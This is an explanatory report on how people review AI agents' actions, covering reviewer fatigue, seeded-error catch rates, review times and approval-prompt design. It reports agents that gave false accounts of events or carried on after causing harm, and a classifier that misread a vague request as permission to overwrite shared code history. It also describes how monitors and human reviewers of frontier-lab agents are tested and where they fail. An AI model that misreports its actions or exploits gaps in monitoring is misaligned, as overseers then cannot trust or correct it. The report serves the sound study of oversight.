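If people catch less as prompts accumulate, a company that asks them about everything may end up with more harm than one that asks selectively. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turned this idea into a model. In it, a guard program gives each proposed action a risk score, lets those below a threshold run, and sends the others to a person. The probability that the person stops a dangerous action is

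r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of requests so far, C is the number that the reviewer can handle before tiring, s is the reliability lost with each further request, and r_min is the lowest level that reliability can reach. Turan sets s at 0.02 and r_min at 0.2.

For example, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 stops every dangerous action up to the 25th request. Reliability then falls by 0.02 with each further request, to 0.6 at the 45th and 0.2 at the 65th, where it stays.

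Turan applied the formula to 125 agent actions, 83 of them labelled dangerous. If the guard sends all 125 to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous actions get through. The best threshold sends only 80 actions (64%), which lowers that share to 42%. If dangerous actions were spread evenly through the queue, the reviewer's average reliability would be just under half over 125 requests and about 65% over 80. At this threshold, some dangerous actions run without review, but the reviewer stops enough of the others to make up for it. With a capacity of 50, the best threshold sends 72% of the actions.

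Turan acknowledges that this is a simulation. It involved no actual reviews, and the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. The formula also assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, although Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even at the start, and it doesn't let reviewers recover during breaks. The simulation is useful because it illustrates how a harmless request can make a reviewer more likely to miss a later dangerous one, by using up attention. The size of this effect for real developers depends on how their attention declines with each request, which researchers would have to measure.

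The study also raises the problem of deciding what counts as an error. Turan had three versions of a language model label the 125 actions, one instructed to be cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic version labeled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one labeled 45 safe. People might agree more or less than the models standing in for them, but a catch rate is meaningful only for actions that nearly everyone would want stopped.

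### Approving and interrupting

A person can also stop a bad action by interrupting the agent while it works. If only the errors caught matter, a well-timed interruption is worth as much as a refusal. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that people shift from one to the other with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure is over 40%. Over the same range of experience, interruptions become more frequent, from about 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9%. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent stops.)

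Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. In its view, new users check each step beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users watch and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported instead that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both readings fit the data, because the interruption rate nearly doubles with experience but more than nine turns in ten still go uninterrupted.

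Users also interrupt for reasons other than catching an error. Anthropic's own model sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections, in 17% Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Nobody counted the harmful actions that users failed to interrupt. Experienced users may also have more reason to interrupt, because an agent that doesn't stop for approval can do more in one turn before anyone objects.

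Interruption works best when there is time to notice the problem and a way to undo it. It might come too late with the cleanup script. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its API are irreversible, so a system that required approval for those actions and monitored the others would need few prompts. But someone or something would have to recognise the irreversible actions in advance.

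### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

An organisation can use seeded errors to measure its reviewers' catch rate. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends inserting invented failures, known bad outputs or replays of near misses into the stream of approvals and measuring what reviewers catch. For a replay, the organisation may first have to establish the right answer. The report suggests giving people enough time and resources to examine the case, then comparing their verdict with what reviewers catch under a normal workload.

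To replay the cleanup case, the software would show a developer the same command during ordinary work. It would record a catch if the developer refused or asked to see the file. If the developer approved, it would record a miss without running the command.

Reid and colleagues also want organisations to set a maximum load for each reviewer and to track how many seeded errors reviewers catch, alongside measures such as approvals per hour. When the load exceeds the limit, the organisation should slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Organisations could then use the catch rate to help set the workload, instead of guessing how many approvals a person can manage.

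Reviewers' impressions are a poor substitute for such tests. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the available checks did not catch. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 10 of 36 defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). After 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

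Between the rounds, participants saw how well their first solutions had done. This feedback may have made them better at finding defects. If so, seeded errors could train reviewers as well as test them. But every participant received the feedback, so practice alone might explain the improvement.

Measuring one person this way is slow. A developer given one seeded error a week would get about 50 in a year. If they caught ten, their estimated catch rate would be 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. These tests will usually be more informative about a team or a prompt design than about an individual.

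### Catch rates for whole companies

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants the companies that build the most advanced models to report such figures to governments. These companies use agents to do much of their research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates that dedicated human safety reviewers see less than 0.01% of what the agents do. Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of them.

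At that scale, people could catch most of the errors in the cases they see but very few of the errors overall. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose planting flaws across all the agents' activity and reporting the share that gets past both the monitoring software and the human reviewers. For major decisions that a company reserves for people, such as whether to release a model, they also propose reporting the share of deliberately flawed proposals that staff override.

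Other industries already test reviewers on cases with known answers. US airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray displays. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the regulator knows, and face sanctions if they don't. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of this kind for the people who review AI agents' work at the leading companies, although Apollo has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automatic checks.

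They also want companies to report how long a catch takes. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A catch rate that counted this as a success would be a poor measure of how much damage the agent could have done in the meantime.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) starts from real defects instead. It proposes that companies record each defect in AI-generated work, its severity, whether a person reviewed the work, and whether the defect was found during the review or afterwards. This avoids artificial errors, but it counts only the defects that somebody eventually finds, and the figures arrive late. If nobody ever noticed the missing customer rows, the company would record the approval of the cleanup script as a success.

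### Artificial errors and gamed targets

A catch rate depends heavily on which errors the tester plants. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed the hidden defect 75% of the time in one task, on billing, and 8% of the time in another. A company could therefore greatly raise its reported rate by planting easier errors, without improving its reviewers.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures, which has left the research disconnected from practice. Real reviewers have deadlines, know their own projects and can ask a colleague. They also face errors that nobody anticipated. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI systems make mistakes in patterns that people don't detect by reviewing outputs, and researchers can't plant a type of mistake in a test if they don't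 yet know about it. Replaying real accidents helps, but only for accidents that resemble past ones.

People may also behave differently when they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues expect seeded errors to overstate how much reviewers catch in practice. Reviewers who know that seeded errors are common may watch for them or learn to recognise the testers' writing style.

A catch-rate target also gives reviewers and companies an incentive to game it. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the catch rate can refuse anything unfamiliar. A company can, more subtly, train its staff on exactly the kinds of error the test contains. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an AI researcher who similarly complains that the more concrete a fixed limit on automated research is, the less it has to do with the danger that prompted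 it.

Outside testers can reduce this problem by keeping the errors they plant secret. When Apollo tested auto mode, it shared one set of harmful actions with Anthropic, which used them to improve the classifier. Apollo then tested the classifier again on a second set that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the actions in that set that it had previously missed, so the improvement extended beyond the first set. The same method would work for human reviewers only as long as they didn't tell one another what the planted errors looked like.

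### Responsibility and consent

Suppose the errors were perfectly realistic and nobody gamed the test. If catch rate were the only standard, a company with results like Anthropic's could drop the human reviewer and lose half a percentage point. Many people would still object, because besides stopping mistakes, an approval can make someone answerable for the action and give the agent permission to act on the user's property.

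Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can penalize an AI system or hold it accountable for what it does. If a classifier allows the cleanup script, responsibility has to rest with the company that built the classifier, the employer that switched it on or the developer who gave the agent the task, and the classifier's catch rate doesn't help decide which.

Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension "meaningless". They propose that independent auditors pick a piece of AI-assisted research and question the people responsible for it, as examiners question a doctoral candidate. Those people would have to explain its design and behaviour without help from an AI system. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. The audit tests understanding more directly than seeded errors do, since a reviewer may reject a bad command because a warning label is red, without understanding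 the command. But it doesn't show whether someone checked the work carefully before approving it. A developer who could explain every line of the cleanup script on Thursday may still have approved it on Tuesday without noticing which database it would reach.

Consent is harder to separate from catching errors than the objection assumes, because whether an action is an error can depend on what the user asked for. Deleting test rows from a database, for example, is a mistake if the developer wanted only the temporary files gone. In most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The user could have corrected that at once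 by saying they had never asked for it, without any skill at spotting dangerous commands.

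## Does more time make a review better?

Software could enforce a minimum review time by keeping the approve button inactive until that time has passed. Some reported reviews were so quick that almost any minimum would have ruled them out.

### Reviews that took seconds

In many US states, a doctor must review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on these reviews at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

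An algorithm checked each test or procedure against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it. Former employees said that doctors then signed the mismatches in batches, without opening the patients' files. One former doctor said that 50 claims took ten seconds, or a fifth of a second each, so the 1.2 seconds is probably an average over batches rather than the time anyone spent looking at each claim. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. At one minute per claim, that would have taken about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work.

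Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, but did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers.

Extra time alone would not have turned these denials into reviews, because the doctors didn't have the patients' records in front of them. A slower review can also go wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no previous deficiency, even though doctors use the test to find out whether a patient has one. An independent reviewer later decided that the test had been necessary.

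The other well-known case is military. In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. In a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), one source said they normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. Common Dreams reported that another source, B., spoke of "just a few seconds". The 20-second figure is one person's estimate of their usual practice, and nobody has published a measurement.

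The investigation relied on six unnamed intelligence sources, according to The Conversation. Meyer (2024) acknowledged in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands* that Fortune could not verify their accounts. The army denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

If the sources are right, the officers were checking whether the target was a man. Twenty seconds was enough for that, but far too short to establish whether he was a militant. Meyer also reports the sources' claim that the army knew the system was only 90% accurate. Checking the target's sex could catch cases where the system had marked a woman, but not cases where it had marked a man by mistake.

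In both cases, the reported speed is good evidence that reviewers didn't examine the material behind the proposal. This inference doesn't depend on a theory of how people think, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. But a regulator can't use the reported speed to determine how many seconds would have been enough.

### What happens when people slow down

Experiments on reasoning give some idea of how much extra time helps. De Neys cites the study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll for a fall in accuracy from 62% to 52% under constraints on thinking. The researchers told the more accurate group to reflect deeply on each problem and the other to give the first answer that came to mind, so the ten-point difference doesn't show how much a reviewer would gain from more time alone. A third group, which received no instruction about speed, is the more useful comparison.

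The hurried group answered 52.2% of the problems correctly, the uninstructed group 58.9% and the reflective group 61.6%. Compared with no instruction, hurrying lowered the score by 6.7 percentage points, while slowing down raised it by only 2.7. The reflective group did take longer, so the instruction had worked. But its small advantage over the uninstructed group was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for what the participants already knew.

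Knowledge made a much bigger difference. At least a day before the main test, participants had answered two easy questions, with no tempting wrong answer, on the principle behind each type of problem. In the uninstructed group, people who got both easy questions right solved 68.5% of the matching hard problems, compared with 26.5% for those who got both wrong. Some of that gap must reflect general ability, but more time would still be of little use to someone who doesn't know the relevant principle. A developer who doesn't know that the settings file determines which database a script will reach could look at the cleanup command for another minute and still not know which database it would affect.

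Money can also make people slow down without making them more accurate. Enke and colleagues offered participants in Nairobi the equivalent of a month's salary for correct answers. The participants took substantially longer, but their accuracy stayed largely the same on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, the Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the bat-and-ball problem, accuracy rose from about 35% to 48%. Most people already know the arithmetic needed for at least one of the test's questions, so extra effort could help there.

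These results support a ban on rushing reviewers more strongly than they support a compulsory wait. But the gap between the two policies may be smaller at work. The uninstructed participants gained only their own time by finishing early, whereas a developer wants the cleanup done and the agent is paused until the developer answers. If working reviewers already behave like the hurried group, slowing them down might recover several of the 6.7 points.

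Spiliopoulos and Ortmann (2017), in *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, write that hurried people gather less information, go through it faster and concentrate on a few features of the options. A hurried reviewer of the cleanup command might read the word "cleanup" and little else. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann also cite studies in which people changed their behaviour because they wrongly believed they were short of time. A screen that repeatedly shows that the agent is waiting could therefore hurry a developer who has no deadline.

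Slower decisions were also modestly better in Forst and Glöckner's stock-picking experiment. But no group worked at its own pace, so the difference could be because hurrying hurt, reflection helped, or both.

### How long right and wrong answers take

An auditor usually has different evidence, a record of how long people took when they chose their own pace. This record is useful only if good decisions take noticeably longer than bad ones.

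Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017), in *Slower is not always better*, timed 391 students on the three questions of the Cognitive Reflection Test. Besides the bat and ball, the test asks:

- If 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long would 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? (The tempting answer is 100 minutes. The right one is 5, because each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes.)
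- A patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. How long did it take to cover half the lake? (The tempting answer is 24 days. The right one is 47.)

Students who spent longer in total tended to get more answers right, but the correlation was only 0.18, so time was associated with about 3% of the variation in scores (0.18 squared). The median times for each kind of answer were as follows.

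| Problem | Correct answer | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bat and ball | 35.0 seconds | 19.4 seconds | 27.3 seconds |
| Widgets | 28.8 seconds | 24.3 seconds | 34.3 seconds |
| Lily pads | 28.2 seconds | 25.0 seconds | 50.6 seconds |

Only the bat-and-ball problem showed a statistically reliable difference in response time between correct answers and tempting wrong ones. On the lily-pad problem, the slowest students gave some other wrong answer. Stupple and colleagues suggest that these students worked hard at a calculation the problem doesn't need, and call such people "cognitive wastrels". The problem is easy for anyone who notices that the patch was half its final size the day before.

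Suppose an auditor used these times to screen out careless answers, accepting only those that took at least 30 seconds. On the lily pad problem, this rule would reject more than half of the correct answers and accept more than half of the wrong answers in the last column. It would do better on the bat-and-ball problem, but to rely on the rule, the auditor would have to know in advance which kind of problem the reviewer faced.

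The students who gave a tempting wrong answer typically took 19 to 25 seconds, a long time for an answer that is supposed to be immediate. They spent part of that time reading and typing. Stupple and colleagues suggest that some students also doubted the answer but gave it because they couldn't find a better one, or spent the time finding reasons for it. Reviewers who approve a command after a long pause may have done the same.

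### Easy choices and hard ones

Decision time also depends on how close the options are. In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) warn against concluding that a quick choice was intuitive or a slow one deliberate. Their argument draws on sequential-sampling models, which Hayes and his co-authors favour. In these models, evidence builds up until one option is far enough ahead.

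A simple version with invented numbers shows how this works. A developer decides as soon as one option leads by 12 points. The agent first asks to delete a folder that the developer has just told it to delete. The evidence favours approval by 6 points a second, so the decision takes 2 seconds. Next, the agent asks to rename a function, and the developer likes the old and new names almost equally. The evidence favours the new name by only 1 point a second, so the decision takes 12 seconds. (The real models add random variation, so that times differ and the weaker option sometimes wins.)

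A log would show that the developer spent six times as long on the name as on the deletion. Yet the developer used the same process both times, and the deletion mattered more. The cleanup script would also get a quick approval, because everything on the screen supports approving it.

Krajbich and colleagues illustrate the danger of assuming that faster choices are intuitive with two imaginary experimenters who each want to know whether people intuitively prefer ale or bourbon. One happens to offer better ales, so most of the easy choices favour ale and people choose it faster. The other offers better bourbons and finds the reverse. The two could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which drink people intuitively prefer.

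The same thing happened with real data. In one experiment, 25 people made 70 choices between keeping more money and giving more to someone else. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1, a statistically significant difference that might suggest selfishness is intuitive. But the options mostly favoured selfishness, and people chose it 64% of the time. Once the researchers accounted for how strongly each person preferred one option to the other, the difference was no longer detectable. They also reran a well-known cooperation experiment with three different costs of cooperating. By changing the cost, they could reproduce, remove or reverse the original link between speed and generosity.

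Claude Code's users approve nearly all permission prompts, and most of these approvals are probably easy choices. Refusals would then tend to be slower than approvals, even if reviewers gave both the same kind of thought. An auditor who saw this pattern in approval logs might mistake it for proof that reviewers stop to deliberate when something looks dangerous.

### What response times can still show

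Some dual-process theorists accept this criticism but think it applies to fewer studies than Krajbich and his co-authors imply. In *Rethinking fast and slow*, Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) replied that their field already called this mistake the "labeling fallacy" and that many dual-process theories don't depend on it. They think response times are useful when an experimenter changes one feature of a problem and measures how much longer people take.

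In one problem, participants learn that there is a 99.5% chance that a man called Paul is a nurse, then read a description that makes him sound like a doctor. Most people go with the description. But in a 2008 study by De Neys and Glumicic, people who did so took about five seconds longer than when the numbers and the description agreed. The extra time suggests that they noticed the conflict, although it didn't change their answer.

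Pennycook and colleagues concede that sequential-sampling models also predict that conflict slows people down, but they argue that other details fit two kinds of thinking better. When the numbers are less extreme, with 700 people in one profession and 300 in the other, people who follow the description slow down less, while people who follow the numbers take just as long as before. Pennycook and colleagues argue that people who follow the numbers have to override the same stereotype in either case, and that this takes most of their time.

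An organisation could use the same method without settling that argument. It could give reviewers pairs of prompts that are identical except for an error planted in one, then compare the times. If reviewers approve both and take no longer over the faulty one, they probably didn't notice anything wrong. If they take several seconds longer and still approve it, they may have had a doubt and dismissed it. These two failures need different remedies, and a catch rate alone wouldn't distinguish them. The students in Cummings and Guerlain's missile experiment fit the first pattern, since their speed didn't differ detectably between right and wrong recommendations.

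Such comparisons work for groups of people on matched problems, but they don't show how many seconds must pass before a single approval counts as deliberate. De Neys admits that dual-process theory sets no such threshold. He recommends interpreting time limits relatively, so that a shorter deadline gives people less opportunity to deliberate than a longer one on the same task.

His own model gives another reason to doubt that a fixed number exists. In it, a reviewer with one strong intuition doesn't start to deliberate. A countdown on the screen doesn't by itself create a competing intuition, so the reviewer could wait 30 seconds and remain as sure as at the start.

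### A minimum based on reading speed

A regulator could set a minimum review time without relying on psychology, by basing it on how long the prompt takes to read. Adults read ordinary English silently at about 240 words a minute, or four words a second, so the minimum for a 120-word prompt would be 30 seconds.

Comparing the time spent on a review with the time needed to read the material is a good test for extreme cases. In 1.2 seconds, a doctor could read about five words of a claim. In twenty seconds, an officer could read about 80 words, which might cover a short summary of the intelligence on a target but not the intelligence itself.

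A fair version would need some leeway, because some people read twice as fast as others and a practised reviewer can skip the parts of a prompt that are the same every time. The developer may also have read the agent's explanation while it was still working, before the prompt appeared. An auditor could allow for this by assuming 480 words a minute. That would halve the minimum for a 120-word prompt to 15 seconds, and an approval after two seconds would still stand out.

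But the calculation fails for the cleanup command, because reading isn't the same as checking. The table applies the same reading speed to four things a developer might read, assuming the script has 400 lines of about eight words each.

| Text | Words | Time at 240 words a minute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `python3 scripts/cleanup.py` | 2 | half a second |
| "deletes 1,200 customer rows from the live database, no backup found" | 11 | about 3 seconds |
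| A full approval prompt | 120 | 30 seconds |
| The script itself | 3,200 | more than 13 minutes |

The developer who approved the bare command after one second spent twice the minimum time on it. Checking the command would mean opening the script, finding the lines that delete rows, tracing the database connection to the settings file, working out whether that database is live, counting the matching rows and looking for a backup. A skilled developer could skip most of the 400 lines and might finish in five minutes, 600 times as long as it takes to read the command.

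A rule that based the waiting time on the number of words in the prompt would also encourage companies to explain less. A company that explained the command's effects in 120 words would have to make its users wait half a minute, while one that displayed only the command could let them approve it almost at once. The warning in the second row takes three seconds to read and would probably have been enough for a sound refusal.

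A better minimum review time would come from measuring how long the check itself takes. Researchers could give capable developers a class of commands, some with harmful effects, and time the developers who find the harm. If nobody finds it in less than a minute, an approval after ten seconds is very unlikely to have included a proper check. This method still doesn't require a definition of deliberation, but it does require a separate test for each class of command and each prompt design, because a tool that displayed the name of the database would make the check quicker.

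### Waits, budgets and logs

A rule about review time can, for example, make the reviewer wait before approving, give the reviewer a certain amount of time for a set of decisions, or have the software record how long each decision took.

A reviewer may spend an enforced wait checking the script, answering a message or looking at the button, and the wait doesn't show which. Waits also add up when prompts are frequent. A developer who receives 200 prompts a day would lose 100 minutes to 30-second waits, nearly all of it on harmless actions, and 30 seconds would still be too short to trace the cleanup script.

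Some laws already give people time to reconsider a decision. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann mention cooling-off periods that let consumers cancel an impulsive purchase, and a waiting period before divorce that reduced the divorce rate. The divorce example shows that a delay can change people's decisions, but not that it improves them.

A consumer's cooling-off period comes after the decision, when the buyer can examine the goods, talk to other people and change their mind. An agent could do the equivalent by making the deletion reversible for a day. If customers then complained that their records were missing, the developer could restore them. This would probably protect the database better than making the developer wait 30 seconds for a button to become active, and it wouldn't interrupt anyone's work.

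A reviewer with a time budget decides how to divide it. If the agent asked about only the most consequential tenth of its actions, the same 100 minutes would allow five minutes for each of 20 prompts. There is some evidence that people divide time sensibly. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann cite an experiment by Gabaix and colleagues in which participants had one time limit for a whole set of tasks and gave more time to the harder ones.

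The weakness of a time budget is that reviewers have to recognise which cases are hard. Someone with 100 minutes might spend ten on a long, alarming command that turns out to be harmless, and two seconds on `python3 scripts/cleanup.py`, even though the script could contain harmful code.

An auditor can check a time budget from staffing records, without watching anyone work. The hours available divided by the number of cases is the most time reviewers could have spent per case, on average. If that is less than checking requires, the organisation can't have reviewed every case properly, however conscientious its staff. The Cigna director with 121,000 claims in two months would have had about 12 seconds per claim, even working 200 hours a month. A generous budget shows that proper review was possible, but reviewers may not have used the time.

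A log of review times can show that individual approvals were too quick. A developer who approved a prompt one second after it appeared didn't open the script first. Long times are much harder to interpret. According to Spiliopoulos and Ortmann, very slow responses in experiments, like very quick ones, are often a sign that the participant wasn't taking the task seriously. They add that hardware, software and network delays can distort the measurements, and that a few extreme values can change the conclusions. Averages are especially unreliable, since one prompt left open over lunch could raise the average enough to hide dozens of one-second approvals. The share of approvals below the measured minimum would be a more reliable figure.

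Employers can also use records of review times in ways that make reviews worse. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared cases, according to ProPublica. Punishing quick approvals might work no better, because reviewers could learn to leave prompts open until enough time had passed.

The log would be more informative if it also recorded what the reviewer did. Suppose one developer approves the cleanup script after five minutes without opening it, and another opens both the script and the settings file and refuses after 40 seconds. If the log recorded only time, the first developer would look more careful.

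## Do information, alternatives and forced reflection help reviewers catch errors?

A developer who opens the cleanup script and the settings file is looking for facts that the approval prompt could have displayed. The legal texts call for relevant information but don't specify what that would be for a shell command, and they hardly mention alternatives. Experiments on people who take advice from computers offer some guidance on both. They also test making reviewers think before they accept a suggestion.

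### What the prompt leaves out

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports, and in 105 of them, how users handled approvals contributed to the problem. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports fall into both groups). The researchers argue that prompts show a command when the user needs to know its effects.

A longer prompt can be just as unhelpful. In one of their examples, a user asks OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to replace the word "hello" in a file. To change this one word, Codex asks to run a one-line program that checks whether the file exists, prints an error message if it doesn't, makes the replacement and then searches the file for the old and new words. The prompt also includes an option to skip approval for later commands that use the same editing tool.

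A short command can have effects that its text doesn't show, as the cleanup command does. For example, `cargo build` compiles a program written in Rust, but if the project includes a malicious library, the build can also read the user's login key and change their command-line settings.

Reviewers can't safely rely on the agent's own account. In reports of harm that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and gave a false account of events in 11%. It is therefore better to get the list of effects from software that observes what a command does.

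Zhong and colleagues built such software for files, called YoloFS. It keeps an agent's changes in a holding area, lists them, and lets the user keep or discard them at the end. The researchers gave agents 11 tasks with hidden side effects. Using the list of changes, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed in the holding area, where a user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS and interrupted the user less.

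These tests show that software can collect the information, but they don't show how many users would have read the list and rejected the three bad changes. YoloFS also covers only files, while the cleanup script deletes database rows. Many databases can do something similar with a transaction, a group of changes that the database can still cancel. The script would delete the rows inside a transaction, and the developer would see the number of deleted rows in the prompt before deciding whether to make the deletions permanent.

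The 290 reports can't show how often an uninformative prompt leads to harm, because people mostly publish such reports when something has gone wrong. But they suggest a requirement that is fairly easy to specify. A prompt should state what the action will change, where, how much of it, and whether anyone can undo it. An auditor could check this by running the command on a copy of the data and comparing the result with the prompt.

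### Why plans and explanations can mislead

Many agents also describe what they intend to do and why. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Shipi Dhanorkar, Samir Passi and Mihaela Vorvoreanu of Microsoft studied how developers use these descriptions. They interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, in July and August 2025. Most of the 17 had at least seven years of programming experience. Mitchell and colleagues cite this study for its "faithful proxy" finding.

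The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. The researchers cite five of the 17 who judged the result by the plan when they reviewed it. "I just look at the plan," said one, who didn't care what the agent did in between. This shortcut is understandable, because developers had often spent time drafting the plan with the agent, and a plan is much quicker to read than code. But it works only if the agent does what the plan describes and nothing else. "Remove the temporary test files" would accurately describe what the cleanup agent was trying to do, but it would not mention the customers' rows.

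Besides relying on passing tests, the developers skimmed the agent's summaries and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One said they usually had to trust the model about unfamiliar code libraries. Developers who do this are relying on the agent's explanations when they are least able to check them. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed. One developer, however, read and approved every line, because colleagues might need to know exactly how the code worked.

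Dhanorkar and colleagues asked people about their habits but did not count the errors they missed. Most of the interviewees' comments about these shortcuts concerned finished work, not requests for permission. The interviews are good evidence that experienced developers check a plan instead of the work, but they don't show how often this leads to a bad approval.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, cite experiments in which people accepted wrong advice even when it came with an explanation, and some in which the explanation seemed to make them more likely to accept it. They suggest that people avoid the effort of judging each explanation and instead form a general view of how competent the system is. The presence of an explanation would then make the system seem more competent, whatever the explanation contains.

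*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes the same decisions as weighing the effort of checking against its benefit. People accept the suggestion if checking is hard and seems unlikely to be worth the effort. On this account, an explanation should help when it makes a mistake easier to find.

The two accounts are compatible, and together they suggest what a prompt should contain. "Removing leftover test data so that the next run starts clean" gives the developer a reason to approve but doesn't help them check the command. The developer can immediately compare "Deletes 1,200 rows from the live customer database" with what they asked for. Either sentence would satisfy a rule that only required an explanation.

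### Making people think before they accept

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether design could get people to examine an AI's suggestions more carefully. They borrowed cognitive forcing functions from medicine, where these include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

Participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times out of four. Otherwise, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing another one.

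The researchers recruited 260 people online and analysed the answers of 199. Most of those they excluded had kept choosing ingredients that weren't in the picture. Each participant answered two sets of 12 scored questions, with a different design for each set. Some designs offered no AI at all, and some displayed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The three forcing designs were:

- On demand: the suggestion appeared only if the participant clicked to see it.
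- Answer first: the participant made a choice, then saw the suggestion and could change their mind.
- Wait: the participant saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

The table gives the results for the questions on which the AI was wrong.

| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found the right ingredient to replace | 49% | 8% | 27% |
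| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got both choices right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI in both choices | – | 30% | 26% |

Wrong advice cut the share of people who found the right ingredient by 41 percentage points, and the forcing designs reduced that loss by 19 points. Even with forcing, people did much worse with a wrong AI than with no AI. The drop from 30% to 26% in the last row was not statistically significant. The three forcing designs did not differ detectably, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer making people wait for the advice over making them click to see it.

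Forcing barely changed overall accuracy. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with the forcing designs and 56% with immediate suggestions. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. For an approval prompt, the equivalent would be refusing more harmless commands. That may be worthwhile where a wrong approval is disastrous and a wrong refusal wastes a minute, but the experiment weighted both mistakes equally.

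The study offers mixed evidence for the finding it is often cited for, that people dislike the designs that help them most. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64), but their trust in the AI and their wish to use the system often were not significantly lower. There was a clearer pattern among individuals, as those who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong.

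The researchers also measured "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, to see whether forcing helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, high scorers got both choices right 11% of the time with the forcing designs, compared with 2% with immediate suggestions. For low scorers the rise was from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% for high scorers and from 9% to 26% for low scorers. Forcing may therefore help most reviewers notice that something is wrong, which is the main thing they need to do at an approval prompt, while only those who enjoy effortful thinking go on to work out what to do instead.

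### Later experiments

In an experiment published in January 2026, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied forced reflection to the plans that AI systems now present before or alongside their work. They gave 214 people in Britain and the United States five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft by an AI. Three of the plans contained a planted mistake: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. Participants first rated how ready the work was. They then did one of the following:

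- 60 people simply clicked "Proceed".
- 45 people picked a step in the plan and identified an assumption behind it.
- 50 people named the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- 59 people answered both the assumption and the what-if questions.

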